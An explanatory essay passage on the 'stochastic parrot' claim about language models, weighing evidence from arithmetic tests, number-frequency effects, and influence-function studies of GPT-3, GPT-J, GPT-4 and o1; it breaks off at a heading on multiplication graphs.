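# The "stochastic parrot" claim about language models and the evidence from arithmetic and other tests

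## What the "stochastic parrot" claim says and what could test it

"Stochastic parrot" is a metaphor for large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and a parrot repeats speech without understanding it. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) introduced the metaphor in discussing the risks of building ever larger models. Most of the paper is about other subjects, such as the energy that training consumes and the biases in text from the internet. Google objected to the paper before it appeared, and Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two of its authors who together led an AI ethics team at Google, lost their jobs amid news coverage. The phrase has since spread far beyond the paper, both as an insult and as a theory of how language models work.

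As a theory, the claim has two versions. Some people mean that a system that has only processed text cannot connect words to anything outside text. Others mean that a model pieces together whatever it writes from fragments and surface patterns of its training text, which an experiment could show to be false. Arithmetic became a favourite test of this second version because nobody can write down the answers to all long sums in advance.

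### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. These pieces, called tokens, include common words, parts of rarer words and punctuation marks. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens before it reaches the network. It splits long numbers into tokens of one to three digits, depending on the model. One model may receive 1234567 as 123, 456 and 7, another as 1, 234 and 567, and a third as seven single digits. Splitting into groups of three from the left, as in the first example, is awkward for addition because the position of the units digit within its token depends on the length of the number.

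In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the network works through an enormous body of text. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. To write, the finished model computes probabilities in the same way, picks a token more or less at random, with more probable tokens picked more often, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

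Bender and colleagues define language models by this prediction task. Their definition covers both GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes of training text, and the n-gram models of earlier decades, which usually predicted each word from the previous five or fewer. They add that transformers, the network design used by nearly all current models, take in far longer stretches of text than n-gram models and can keep to a topic over several paragraphs.

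After pretraining, companies now train their models further on examples of instructions with good replies and on scores from human raters. For reasoning models, they add another stage, mostly reinforcement learning, that rewards, for example, final answers that a program has found correct. These models write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

Written steps matter for sums because the network does a fixed amount of computation, one forward pass through its layers, for each token it produces. A model that answers a sum directly has to produce the leading digit first, and that digit can depend on the last digits of the numbers being added. For example, 44,444 + 55,555 is 99,999, but 44,444 + 55,556 is 100,000. With a chain of thought, the model can work from right to left, as children do on paper, and use hundreds of forward passes on one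 problem.

Many chatbots also let the model use tools, such as a calculator or a Python interpreter. If a chatbot multiplies two numbers correctly by running Python, the result is mostly evidence about Python, so testers have to turn the tools off to test the network itself. They also have to guard against contamination, which occurs when the test problems or their answers appear in the training text.

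### The octopus argument

The reasoning behind the metaphor appeared a year before the metaphor itself, in Bender and Koller (2020), *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They argued that a system that learns from form alone cannot learn meaning, whatever its size. By form they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that a speaker can use *e* to evoke. Understanding means recovering *i* from *e*. The intent always concerns something outside language, but not necessarily something physical; it could be a bank account or an imaginary world. They add a second relation, between expressions and their conventional meanings. A conventional meaning stays constant from one use to the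 next, and it must be possible to test it for truth against some model of the world.

Given these definitions, Bender and Koller argue that a learner cannot work out from the training text how expressions pair with intents, because the text contains only the expressions. They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never observed the islands, but it is good at statistics and in time learns to predict B's replies to A with great accuracy. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

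This works for small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how it went, O can still reply "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that in reply to similar messages. A takes this for a meaningful answer because she supplies the meaning herself. But when a bear attacks her and she asks for help making a weapon from some sticks, O can't give a useful answer because it has never connected "stick" or "bear" with any object.

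Their second thought experiment comes closer to arithmetic. In it, a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, and then asked to run a program. Bender and Koller take the meaning of a program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. The code does not contain that function, so they consider the request plainly unfair. They use it to argue that a model can't learn what programs mean from code alone.

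"Climbing towards NLU" answers the objection that there is a great deal of text in the world by arguing that quantity is irrelevant, because people keep forming new intents and O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. The paper does concede that real Java code includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input, and that a learner equipped to recognise such tests would have partial access to meaning. It also exempts systems whose training data pairs texts with labelled relations between them. These concessions matter more now than they did in 2020, because a reasoning model rewarded for correct answers has had a signal of roughly the kind they describe. Arguably, the paper's premise of training on form alone no longer holds for such a model.

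In 2020 Bender and Koller drew some predictions about behaviour from the argument. They wrote that a system that learned only from form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, and in an appendix they judged that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals". Researchers had by then begun to build translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller wrote that if those systems caught up with ordinary ones, the result would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they also offered another interpretation, that such a result would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Under that interpretation, the argument is compatible with any level of performance.

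### Two claims in one sentence

The 2021 paper adopts this view of meaning and adds an account of how language models produce text. Bender and colleagues describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how the forms combine but "without any reference to meaning". They call such a system a "stochastic parrot".

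The words about meaning restate the octopus argument that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot connect it to anything outside language (the *meaning claim*). The words about stitching concern where the output comes from. The empirical version of this is that surface patterns and fragments of the training text are enough to explain what a model writes (the *recombination claim*).

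The recombination claim and the meaning claim need separate treatment, as a pocket calculator shows. It adds correctly without having memorised its answers, but hardly anyone would credit it with communicative intent. If a language model contained a working procedure for addition, the recombination claim would be false for addition, but the meaning claim would be unaffected. Failing at addition would tell us just as little about meaning, since someone who understands what a sum is may still get a long one wrong.

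The recombination claim can fairly be attributed to the paper, because Bender and colleagues support their denial of understanding partly with experiments in which scores fell after other researchers removed accidental cues from test questions. Bender and Koller had described two of these experiments earlier. In the first, BERT, a Google model from 2018, did remarkably well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but its score dropped to chance when researchers added negated versions of the questions to balance the words that had given away the answers. In the second, BERT had been relying on overlap between two sentences to judge whether one followed from the other, and it scored well below chance on examples built to defeat that shortcut. These results are good evidence that a particular model of that period used surface patterns on particular tasks. Similar experiments could also show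 that a later model doesn't rely on such patterns.

Bender and colleagues also write that no "model of the world" lies behind the text a language model generates. Researchers can check this claim, at least in part, by examining whether a network builds internal representations that correspond to something beyond word sequences.

### What the authors have said since

In November 2024 Bender lectured at Harvey Mudd College in California on chatbots as a replacement for search engines. In her slides, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot* (Bender, 2024), she wrote that when the output is correct, "this is just by chance". According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she also told the audience that one might as well ask a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions.

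Taken literally, that remark can be tested with arithmetic. Two three-digit numbers have a sum between 200 and 1,998, so a blind guess would be right about once in 1,800 tries, and any model that does much better refutes the remark. Bender was talking about search, however, and probably meant something weaker. In the same slides, she calls a chatbot that is right 95% of the time arguably more dangerous than one that is right half the time. A system can hardly be right 95% of the time by luck in the ordinary sense, so she more plausibly meant that nothing in the process aims at truth, and that right and wrong answers come about in the same way. This reading is also partly testable, because if correct answers are a by-product of likely wording, they should become rare when the right answer is a string of digits that has never appeared in print.

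Mitchell, who signed the 2021 paper with a pseudonym, returned to the phrase in a March 2026 blog post. A 2026 forum essay, *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, and the comments below it quote her. She applies the phrase to language models but not to "AI systems", the larger products that companies build around them. She also denies that the metaphor implies verbatim playback. On her account, a model learns numerical information about which pieces of text tend to occur in which sequences, then generates text by parroting smaller spans according to how probable they are as a continuation. She is partly warning against people's habit of associating fluent language with intelligence and concluding that there is an intelligence behind it.

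Two months later, Bender (2026) wrote in a post titled *Stochastic Parrots* that the phrase describes what language models are and was never an empirical hypothesis. She calls their output a "remix". She also notes that a commercial product may send a sum to a calculator, in which case a correct answer is not evidence about the language model inside.

The point about calculators is sound, and any careful experiment has to take it into account. But if "stochastic parrot" is a description that follows from the training task alone, no test result can count for or against it, and a critic who holds this view can't cite a model's failure on twelve-digit multiplication as evidence. A description can also be wrong. "Remix" and Mitchell's "smaller spans" are both claims about how the text arises, and the size of the spans matters. A model that correctly adds two ten-digit numbers without tools cannot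 be reusing a span that contains the answer. The wording still fits if the spans can be single digits, but then it also fits anyone who writes in an alphabet.

### Who treats the phrase as a hypothesis

Bender came close to doing so in a public debate in March 2025 with Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher and lead author of a well-known paper that found "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) summarises both positions. Bender held that the claim that these models understand is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence from data open to inspection. In her view, producing text that looks like reasoning tests only how closely the system models its training data, which is the recombination claim or very close to it.

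Bubeck replied indirectly, pointing to the models' progress from high-school mathematics to problems that no person can solve alone. He agreed that benchmarks do not show understanding, which he thinks one can judge only by probing a system in conversation. He closed by calling the models both parrot and spark. The two had not agreed on a test, so no evidence from either could have settled the matter.

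In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) define a "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis", which holds that token co-occurrence, surface syntax and similar patterns ultimately explain what a model does. They leave aside what the 2021 authors intended, test the hypothesis on invented language rules and reject it. They concede that if patterns at any level of abstraction count, practically everything a model does is pattern matching. The hypothesis is therefore meaningful only if "surface" is defined narrowly.

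*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* separates the phrase into at least seven claims. One is that a model is a Markov chain, a table of transition frequencies between tokens. The essay treats this as refuted for transformers, though a commenter objects that Bender and colleagues never said it. Another is that apparent reasoning is a brittle product of training that will fail on unfamiliar problems, which the essay considers the easiest claim to falsify. A third is that language belongs to people who can answer for what they say, which no gain in accuracy could refute. The essay complains that critics who lose on one claim can switch to another without admitting it. That is a fair complaint about some debates, but it doesn't apply to critics who have held the same position throughout.

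Some defenders of the phrase have little interest in test scores. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, reject both the dismissive use of the metaphor and the view that better models should soften the criticism. They ask how these systems work and who bears the burdens they create. Arithmetic tests can help answer the first question but not the second.

### Why arithmetic is a test

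There are 900 three-digit numbers, so there are 900 × 900 = 810,000 ordered pairs of them to add. Bender's slides give the size of a large model's training text as trillions of words, which leaves room for every one of those sums. But the number of pairs grows a hundredfold with each extra digit, to 81 × 10²ⁿ⁻² for *n*-digit numbers, or about 8.1 × 10¹⁹ for ten-digit numbers. Even if every word in a ten-trillion-word training text were a different sum of two ten-digit numbers, the text would cover only about one pair in eight million. The training text therefore could not contain the answers to most sums of randomly chosen numbers, even when the numbers are well short of ten digits.

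Arithmetic is also practical to test because each problem has one right answer, so nobody has to judge whether a reply is good enough. Experimenters can easily generate new problems and increase their size one digit at a time. The usual measure is exact-match accuracy, the share of problems in which every digit is right. It gives no partial credit, so an answer with 49 of 50 digits correct scores the same as nonsense.

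The counting argument rules out stored whole answers but not stored fragments. School addition needs a table of only 200 cases (10 × 10 × 2), one for each pair of digits with or without a carry from the column to the right. Any large training text will contain all of them many times. A system with those 200 facts and the right rule for passing on the carry can add numbers of any length. The dispute is therefore about whether a model has learned that general rule or only patterns that imitate it on the sums people usually write down.

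### Four hypotheses and the curves they predict

Suppose first that a model stores answers, and that it has stored up to a billion different sums for each number length, spread evenly over the possible pairs. Its accuracy would be perfect up to four digits, because there are only 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. It would drop to about 12% at five digits, then fall by a factor of a hundred with each additional digit. Success should also depend on the individual problem, with the model getting well-known sums right and similar ones wrong.

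A surface heuristic is a shortcut that works for many problems without being correct in general. Different shortcuts for addition predict different accuracy curves. Accuracy will collapse quickly if a shortcut gets only the last digit and the rough magnitude right and fills in the middle digits at random. A better shortcut might add each column correctly but determine the carry into it from only the two digits immediately to the right. This fails when a carry has to pass through a column that adds up to nine. In 347 + 158, the units add up to 15 and the tens to 9. The shortcut carries 1 into the tens and writes 0 there, but it doesn't carry 1 into the hundreds because 4 + 5 is less than 10, so it gives 405 instead of 505.

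With random digits, a column adds up to ten or more 45% of the time and to exactly nine 10% of the time, so the shortcut goes wrong at 0.45 × 0.10 = 4.5% of neighbouring pairs of columns. The chance *P*(*n*) that a sum of *n* columns contains no such pair satisfies *P*(*n*) = *P*(*n*−1) − 0.045 × *P*(*n*−2), with *P*(0) = *P*(1) = 1.

If the model runs an exact algorithm without error, its accuracy should stay at 100% for as long as it has room to write. The remaining hypothesis is that it runs an exact algorithm with a small chance of error at each step. If that chance is ε and the errors are independent, accuracy after n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls steadily as n grows even though the algorithm is correct. The table compares the four hypotheses, with ε set to 4.5%.

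| Digits in each number | Stored answers (a billion per length) | Shortcut that looks one column back | Exact algorithm | Exact algorithm, 4.5% error per column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 87% |
| 5 | 12% | 83% | 100% | 79% |
| 10 | about 0% | 65% | 100% | 63% |
| 20 | about 0% | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| 50 | about 0% | 9% | 100% | 10% |

The shortcut uses a wrong rule for addition and the error-prone algorithm uses the right one, but their curves of accuracy against length are so similar that an experimenter could not tell which of them produced the data. Yet people regularly treat a falling curve as proof that a model only imitates arithmetic. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, object to that inference. They trace wrong answers on long repetitive tasks to small errors that accumulate until they cross a threshold. The errors arise in the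 network's attention mechanism, which selects which earlier tokens to draw on. They offer this explanation as an alternative to the "collapse of reasoning" that others have seen in such results.

A smooth decline in accuracy that fits a formula for accumulating errors is equally weak evidence that the underlying procedure is correct, since the shortcut in the table would fit such a formula too. To distinguish the shortcut from a correct algorithm with random slips, an experimenter has to hold the problem length fixed and look at which problems fail. The shortcut always gets 347 + 158 wrong and always gets 312 + 154, which involves no carrying, right. The algorithm with random slips should do about equally well on both.

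Repeating the test also helps to distinguish slips from a wrong rule. A network's parameters do not change between attempts, so it will normally repeat its mistakes exactly unless the experimenter lets it choose tokens randomly or varies something irrelevant, such as the wording of the request. With that variation, slips produce different wrong answers, which a majority vote over many attempts will mostly remove, while a wrong rule keeps producing the same wrong answer, which wins the vote.

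## GPT-3's arithmetic and the frequency of numbers in training text

Bender and Koller's doubts about "Three plus five equals" came from a small trial of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. They entered those four words and printed the first five continuations. Four gave a wrong answer (seven, six, ten and five), and the other turned into a conversation between fictional characters.

The trial was informal, and the prompt made the task harder than it looks. Its four words don't indicate an exercise, and most of the continuations read like fiction, where a character may well get a sum wrong. Still, Bender and Koller had extended their conclusion from GPT-2 to "any pure LM", and a result from the same year contradicted that prediction. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reported that GPT-3, which had also learned only by predicting text, scored 100% on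 two-digit addition.

### How GPT-3 scored

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on ten arithmetic tasks, with 2,000 random problems in each. For two-digit addition, they drew both numbers at random from 0 to 99 and asked, for example, "What is 48 plus 76?" The longer tasks worked the same way, with numbers up to 99,999. GPT-3 had to give the answer without any working, and only an exact answer counted as correct. The prompt began with several solved problems of the same kind in the few-shot setting and included none in the zero-shot setting. Neither setting changed the network's parameters.

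The table shows the scores for addition and subtraction. The zero-shot figures come from a reprint in *a survey on GPT-3* (2022). The last column gives the calculated accuracy of a system that adds the digits in each place correctly but never carries.

| Digits (at most) | Addition, few-shot | Addition, zero-shot | Subtraction, few-shot | Subtraction, zero-shot | Addition without carrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
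| 2 | 100% | 76.9% | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55% |
| 3 | 80.2% | 34.2% | 94.2% | 48.3% | 30% |
| 4 | 25.5% | 4.0% | 26.8% | 7.5% | 17% |
| 5 | 9.3% | 0.7% | 9.9% | 0.8% | 9% |

A single solved example in the prompt raised GPT-3's accuracy on two-digit addition from 76.9% to 99.6%, so many of its zero-shot errors came from not recognising the task. Multiplication was much harder. Even in the few-shot setting, GPT-3 multiplied two-digit numbers correctly only 29.2% of the time, and it solved 21.3% of problems like 6 + (4 × 8), which combine two operations on single digits.

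Accuracy depended heavily on model size. The next largest version of GPT-3, with 13 billion parameters instead of 175 billion, solved two-digit additions and subtractions only about half the time and scored below 10% on the other arithmetic tests.

These scores are out of date. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four open models that were smaller than GPT-3 and had no further training on instructions or arithmetic. They got between 98.5% and 100% of simple additions and subtractions right. Models can now do far longer sums as well. But people still argue about where GPT-3's answers came from, and they repeat the same arguments about each new model.

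### Stored answers or stored columns

Brown and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 could have memorised the answers. They searched the training text for the three-digit test problems, with additions written as "123 + 456 =" or "123 plus 456", and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 had answered about 1,600 of the additions correctly, so memory of those passages could explain about 1% of its correct additions.

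This search would have missed a sum laid out in columns, a row in a table of accounts or the same two numbers in the opposite order. It also covered only the three-digit problems. A large training text could easily contain all the two-digit sums, so the perfect score on those is weak evidence that GPT-3 calculated the answers.

The five-digit score, though low, is better evidence that GPT-3 was not recalling stored answers. There are ten billion ordered pairs of numbers below 100,000. To get 9.3% of them right from memory, GPT-3 would have needed about 465 million stored sums, even if each sum covered both orders of its two numbers. At 21 characters each, these would take up about 10 gigabytes, nearly 2% of GPT-3's training text. It seems unlikely that web pages and books contain that much five-digit addition when the search found less than 1% of the three-digit additions.

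Limited storage capacity doesn't explain the smaller version's failures either. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which offer nothing to learn except the strings themselves, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Their models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. If the same rate held at 13 billion, GPT-3's second-largest version could have stored some 47 billion bits. A list of all 10,000 two-digit sums takes fewer than 100,000 bits, yet that version got about half of them wrong.

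Brown and colleagues also looked at GPT-3's wrong answers. The model often forgot to carry a 1, which they took as a sign that it was "actually attempting to perform the relevant computation rather than memorizing a table". Missed carries are evidence against GPT-3 having memorised whole answers, because a memorised answer would include the effect of the carry. But a system that had memorised the sums of single digits, and wrote the columns side by side, would make the same mistake. The errors are therefore still consistent with the claim that GPT-3 recombines fragments of its training text, if the fragments can be as small as single-digit sums. Brown and colleagues didn't report how many of these errors they found, so it's unclear what share of the wrong answers they account for.

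The last column of the table gives the accuracy expected of a system that never carries. Two random digits add up to nine or less 55% of the time. The system is right when this happens in every column except the leftmost, where it can write both digits of the sum. Its accuracy on *n*-digit numbers is therefore 0.55ⁿ⁻¹, or about 9% for five digits, which is almost exactly GPT-3's score. The agreement may be a coincidence, but it undercuts Brown and colleagues' conclusion that the scores on four and five digits suggest some capacity to generalise to longer numbers, because a system could have scored 9% on five digits without ever carrying. On two and three digits, GPT-3 did much better than such a system would, so it must have carried correctly in most of the problems that required it.

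Tests of later models suggest that carries are only part of the difficulty. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) sorted additions by the length of the numbers and by the longest chain of carries. Accuracy generally fell as the numbers grew longer, but among numbers of the same length it did not fall steadily as the chain of carries grew. A steady fall would be expected if failure to pass carries along were the main cause of error.

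### Counting numbers in a training text

If a model builds its answers from fragments of text, it might do better with numbers that appear more often in its training text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They could not use GPT-3 because OpenAI had not released its training text, so they used three models from the research group EleutherAI, the largest of which was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. All three were trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection of text.

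They counted how often each whole number of up to six digits appeared in the Pile, and how often two numbers appeared within five words of each other, such as 23 and 18, or 23 and their product, 414. Then they wrote 5,000 multiplications and 5,000 additions, with the first number below 100 and the second between 1 and 50. Each prompt contained zero to sixteen solved examples, and they averaged the results over five random choices of examples.

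Their main measure is the performance gap, the accuracy on the most frequent tenth of the terms minus the accuracy on the least frequent tenth:

Δ = Acc(top 10%) − Acc(bottom 10%)

If a model's accuracy were unrelated to frequency, its gap would be about zero. GPT-J's gaps, measured in percentage points, were far from zero.

| Task | Solved examples | Overall accuracy | Gap by frequency of first operand | Gap by frequency of both operands together | Gap by frequency of first operand and answer together |
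|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9% | 73.3 | 77.7 | 82.6 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| Addition | 16 | 88.6% | 16.4 | 27.3 | 31.0 |

Accuracy could differ considerably even between neighbouring numbers. GPT-J was over 20 percentage points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23, which is less frequent. The two smaller models were less accurate overall and succeeded mostly on frequent numbers. Even the "rare" numbers occurred millions of times in the Pile, so the low scores cannot be explained by a near-absence of those numbers from the training text.

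Razeghi and colleagues found one clear exception. When GPT-J converted decades to years, the gap was 38.8 points with two solved examples but vanished with eight, as accuracy reached 99.6%. They suggest that the model could generalise here because the task only requires adding a zero, but acknowledge that they may have counted the wrong terms. When the model converted minutes to seconds, the gap was still 82.7 points with sixteen examples, and accuracy was 58.4%. The gap has to close as accuracy approaches 100%, so it is most informative for tasks that a model performs badly.

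The comparison is confounded because numbers that are frequent in text tend to be small or round, which also makes them easier to multiply. Multiplying by 2 or by 10 would be easy even if those numbers were rare. Counting pairs does not solve this, since small operands and small products probably also appear together more often. Razeghi and colleagues write that they are not making a causal claim and may not have eliminated every confounder. They do recommend showing that a model's performance is robust to these frequencies before crediting it with reasoning.

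Their result also shows a weakness in the contamination checks for GPT-3. Brown and colleagues had searched for the sums in the training text. They had also rescored GPT-3 on many of its other tests after removing questions that shared a run of 13 words with that text, and most scores hardly changed. But a check for long matching passages can't detect an advantage from having seen the number 24 more often than 23.

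### From frequency to recall

Ben Slama and Armetta (2026) draw a much stronger conclusion than Razeghi and colleagues did. In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, they cite the correlation as proof that the network has not mastered the logic of arithmetic but is "limited to reproducing memorized sequences", and they count this as support for the stochastic parrot hypothesis.

The argument assumes, as Razeghi and colleagues explicitly state, that a model with proper arithmetic skills would do about equally well whatever the frequency of the operands. This is true of a pocket calculator, but it may not be true of a system that learns a procedure from examples and sometimes makes errors in carrying it out, because practice with particular numbers may make the steps that involve them more reliable. People who know long multiplication are usually faster and more accurate with numbers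 they use every day, which doesn't mean they can't multiply. Some of their advantage comes from memory, since long multiplication combines remembered times tables with a rule for using them. So a frequency effect could come from recalled answers, from a procedure that runs more reliably on familiar numbers, or from both.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, offer another reason why frequency might affect a system that calculates. Given an input, a language model in effect looks for the most probable output, and by Bayes' rule

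P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

In a task with only one right answer, the first factor on the right should determine the answer, because it is zero for every wrong one. But a neural network's estimates are rarely that exact. If several answers remain possible, the second factor, how common each answer is in text generally, also affects the result. Suppose a model has to count 29 letters, and its estimates of the first factor favour 29 over 30 by three to two. If 30 is twice as common in text, the combined odds of 29 against 30 are three to four, and the model answers 30. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, GPT-4 answered 30 both for a list of 30 letters and for a list of 29.

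They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on counting lists of up to 100 letters or words. Accuracy followed the frequency of the correct number more closely than its size. For GPT-4 counting words, the rank correlation was 0.84 with frequency and 0.70 with size. To address the problem of small and round numbers, they also compared numbers at least twice as frequent as their neighbours up to two places away with those neighbours, so that both groups had the same average size. Both models did much better on the frequent numbers.

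Another experiment varied how common the calculation was. GPT-4 had to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, or multiply it by 7/5 and add 31, which has no particular use. It got 33% right with the first formula and 0% with the second. When McCoy and colleagues changed the inputs so that both formulas gave the same answers, the scores were 44% and 0%, so the answers themselves did not cause the difference.

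One explanation is that GPT-4 had memorised pairs of temperatures. To test this, McCoy and colleagues used inputs above 500 that were not multiples of ten, which excluded 99.8% of the conversions in a sample of web text. Both models did better when the prompt mentioned Celsius and Fahrenheit, but also when it began with an uninformative sentence saying that the task was to return an answer based on an input. Memorised temperatures don't explain the second improvement, because that sentence doesn't mention temperature. The improvement fits better with an ability that the models had but used unreliably, depending on the wording. Similarly, GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when they were written in digits, but only 17% of the time when they were spelled out in alternating capitals and small letters.

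The best evidence in *Embers of Autoregression* for the recombination claim comes from ciphers that shift each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. Decoding them is a kind of arithmetic, and anyone who can undo a shift of one or three can undo a shift of two. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. Only shifts of one, three and thirteen commonly appear online, and GPT-4 scored below 3% on all the others. It had not learned a general rule that works for a shift of any size. Arithmetic in unfamiliar number bases tests for a similar weakness.

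### Frequency effects in a model that works in steps

A year later the same group repeated some of these tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought but disclosed its length in tokens, so the group could measure both o1's accuracy and the amount of work it did.

The differences between common and rare versions of a task had mostly disappeared in o1, which scored about the same on both versions of the formula and cipher tests. It formed acronyms correctly from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time and from the first letters 100% of the time, while GPT-4 had scored 3% and 76%. But o1 still did better when the answer was common. Its accuracy at decoding shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

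Some of the differences between common and rare tasks also reappeared on harder problems. With ordinary lists, o1 sorted words about equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order. When every word began with *i*, so that o1 had to compare later letters, it did substantially better in alphabetical order. It also used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, although it got almost all of them right in both cases.

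This undermines the inference that a model must be recalling answers if it does better on common material. A system that wrote out hundreds or thousands of tokens of working, and solved rare versions of tasks that earlier models had failed, still did better on common material. McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The model may favour probable text at each step of its working, or it may favour a line of reasoning because it leads to a plausible-sounding answer. Neither cause requires the model to have seen the problem before.

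The effect of input frequency may be a better guide to memorisation than the effect of answer frequency. McCoy and colleagues predicted that common answers would help whenever a model was unsure, but that common inputs would matter mainly where the model depended on having met that particular input. Birthdays are the clearest case, because a date of birth can't be worked out from a person's name. GPT-4 gave the right date for 99% of the public figures mentioned most often on web pages, but for only 23% of those mentioned least. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) also found that the frequency of a fact in the training text strongly predicted whether a model recalled it. In most of McCoy and colleagues' text-manipulation tests, however, input frequency had little or no effect. They conjecture that where it does have an effect, the model is at least partly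 remembering individual cases.

By that standard, GPT-J probably did rely on memory when it multiplied. The frequency of the operands greatly affected its accuracy, the products were small enough to be in the training text, and it got only about a third of them right. That pattern is hard to reconcile with a general procedure for multiplication, even allowing for the fact that small and round numbers are easier to multiply. The case is much weaker for addition, where GPT-J was right 88% of the time and the gap between common and rare operands was about 17 points. These results are also very weak evidence about models that now solve such problems almost without error. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) treats frequency in the training text and the way a tokenizer splits numbers as confounds that any comparison of numerical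 answers has to control for.

### Which documents a model learns from

Counting how often numbers appear in training text is an indirect way to find out what a model learned from it. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tried to identify the documents the model had drawn on. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model they chose 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 questions that required simple mathematics, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving an equation for *x*. The models wrote out their steps for the mathematical questions.

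The ideal experiment would remove one document from the training text, train the model again and see whether its answer became less likely. Doing this for millions of documents is impossible, so Ruis and colleagues estimated the result with influence functions:

I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L(x, θ) for its prediction error on document x, and f for its prediction error on the answer. The two gradients ∇ describe how small changes in the parameters would change each error. The matrix H, which describes the curvature of the training objective, converts a change in the weight given to a document into a change in the parameters. A document has a large influence if learning from it moved the parameters in a direction that made the answer much more or less likely. Ruis and colleagues also tested this method on a smaller set of training data. They removed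 the documents it ranked highest and retrained a model, and its accuracy dropped more than when they removed the same number at random.

Ruis and colleagues applied the method to 5 million documents from the models' training text and examined the 500 most influential for each question. These documents included the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger, compared with 7.4% and zero for the mathematical questions. Missing answers in the sample do not fully explain the low figures for mathematics, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions the researchers found answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500.

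The highly ranked documents often explained the method. For 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and all 20 with the larger, the top 100 documents included code or mathematics showing how to calculate a slope. One was a JavaScript function that subtracts the coordinates of two points and divides the results. The same documents also tended to influence answers to questions of the same type with different numbers, whereas answers to factual questions mostly drew on different documents. Some of that overlap came from how the solutions were formatted, but Ruis and colleagues attribute most of it to the shared procedure.

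This is evidence that a model can learn a method from its training text and apply it to other numbers, but it does not show that models always do so. The 5 million documents contain only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training text, and the most influential documents could have been rare ones outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple calculations, partly because the documents they found were so relevant. They also chose types of problem on which the models were already at least 80% accurate, left out the effects of later fine-tuning, and measured influence on only some of the network's parameters. They do not deny that models sometimes retrieve memorised answers. Their results also do not conflict with those for GPT-J, an older model that had to answer without written steps.

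Experiments that change the training text avoid some of these problems. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training models first on sequences generated by simple rules improved particular algorithmic skills, and that different kinds of sequence improved different skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) extended the approach to larger models and found that it also helped them later learn from ordinary language, computer code and mathematics. The sequences contain no facts about the world and no worked answers to the later tasks, so the models must have carried over something more general than fragments of text.

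## The 2023 experiments on multiplication as a chain of steps

The fragments that a model recombines could be pieces of calculation rather than text, such as "7 × 9 = 63, write 3, carry 6", which come up in many different problems. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued in *Faith and Fate* that language models multiply by matching such pieces to ones in their training data, without learning the general procedure that connects them. They called this "linearized subgraph matching". This version of the recombination claim is precise enough to test.

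### A multiplication as a graph

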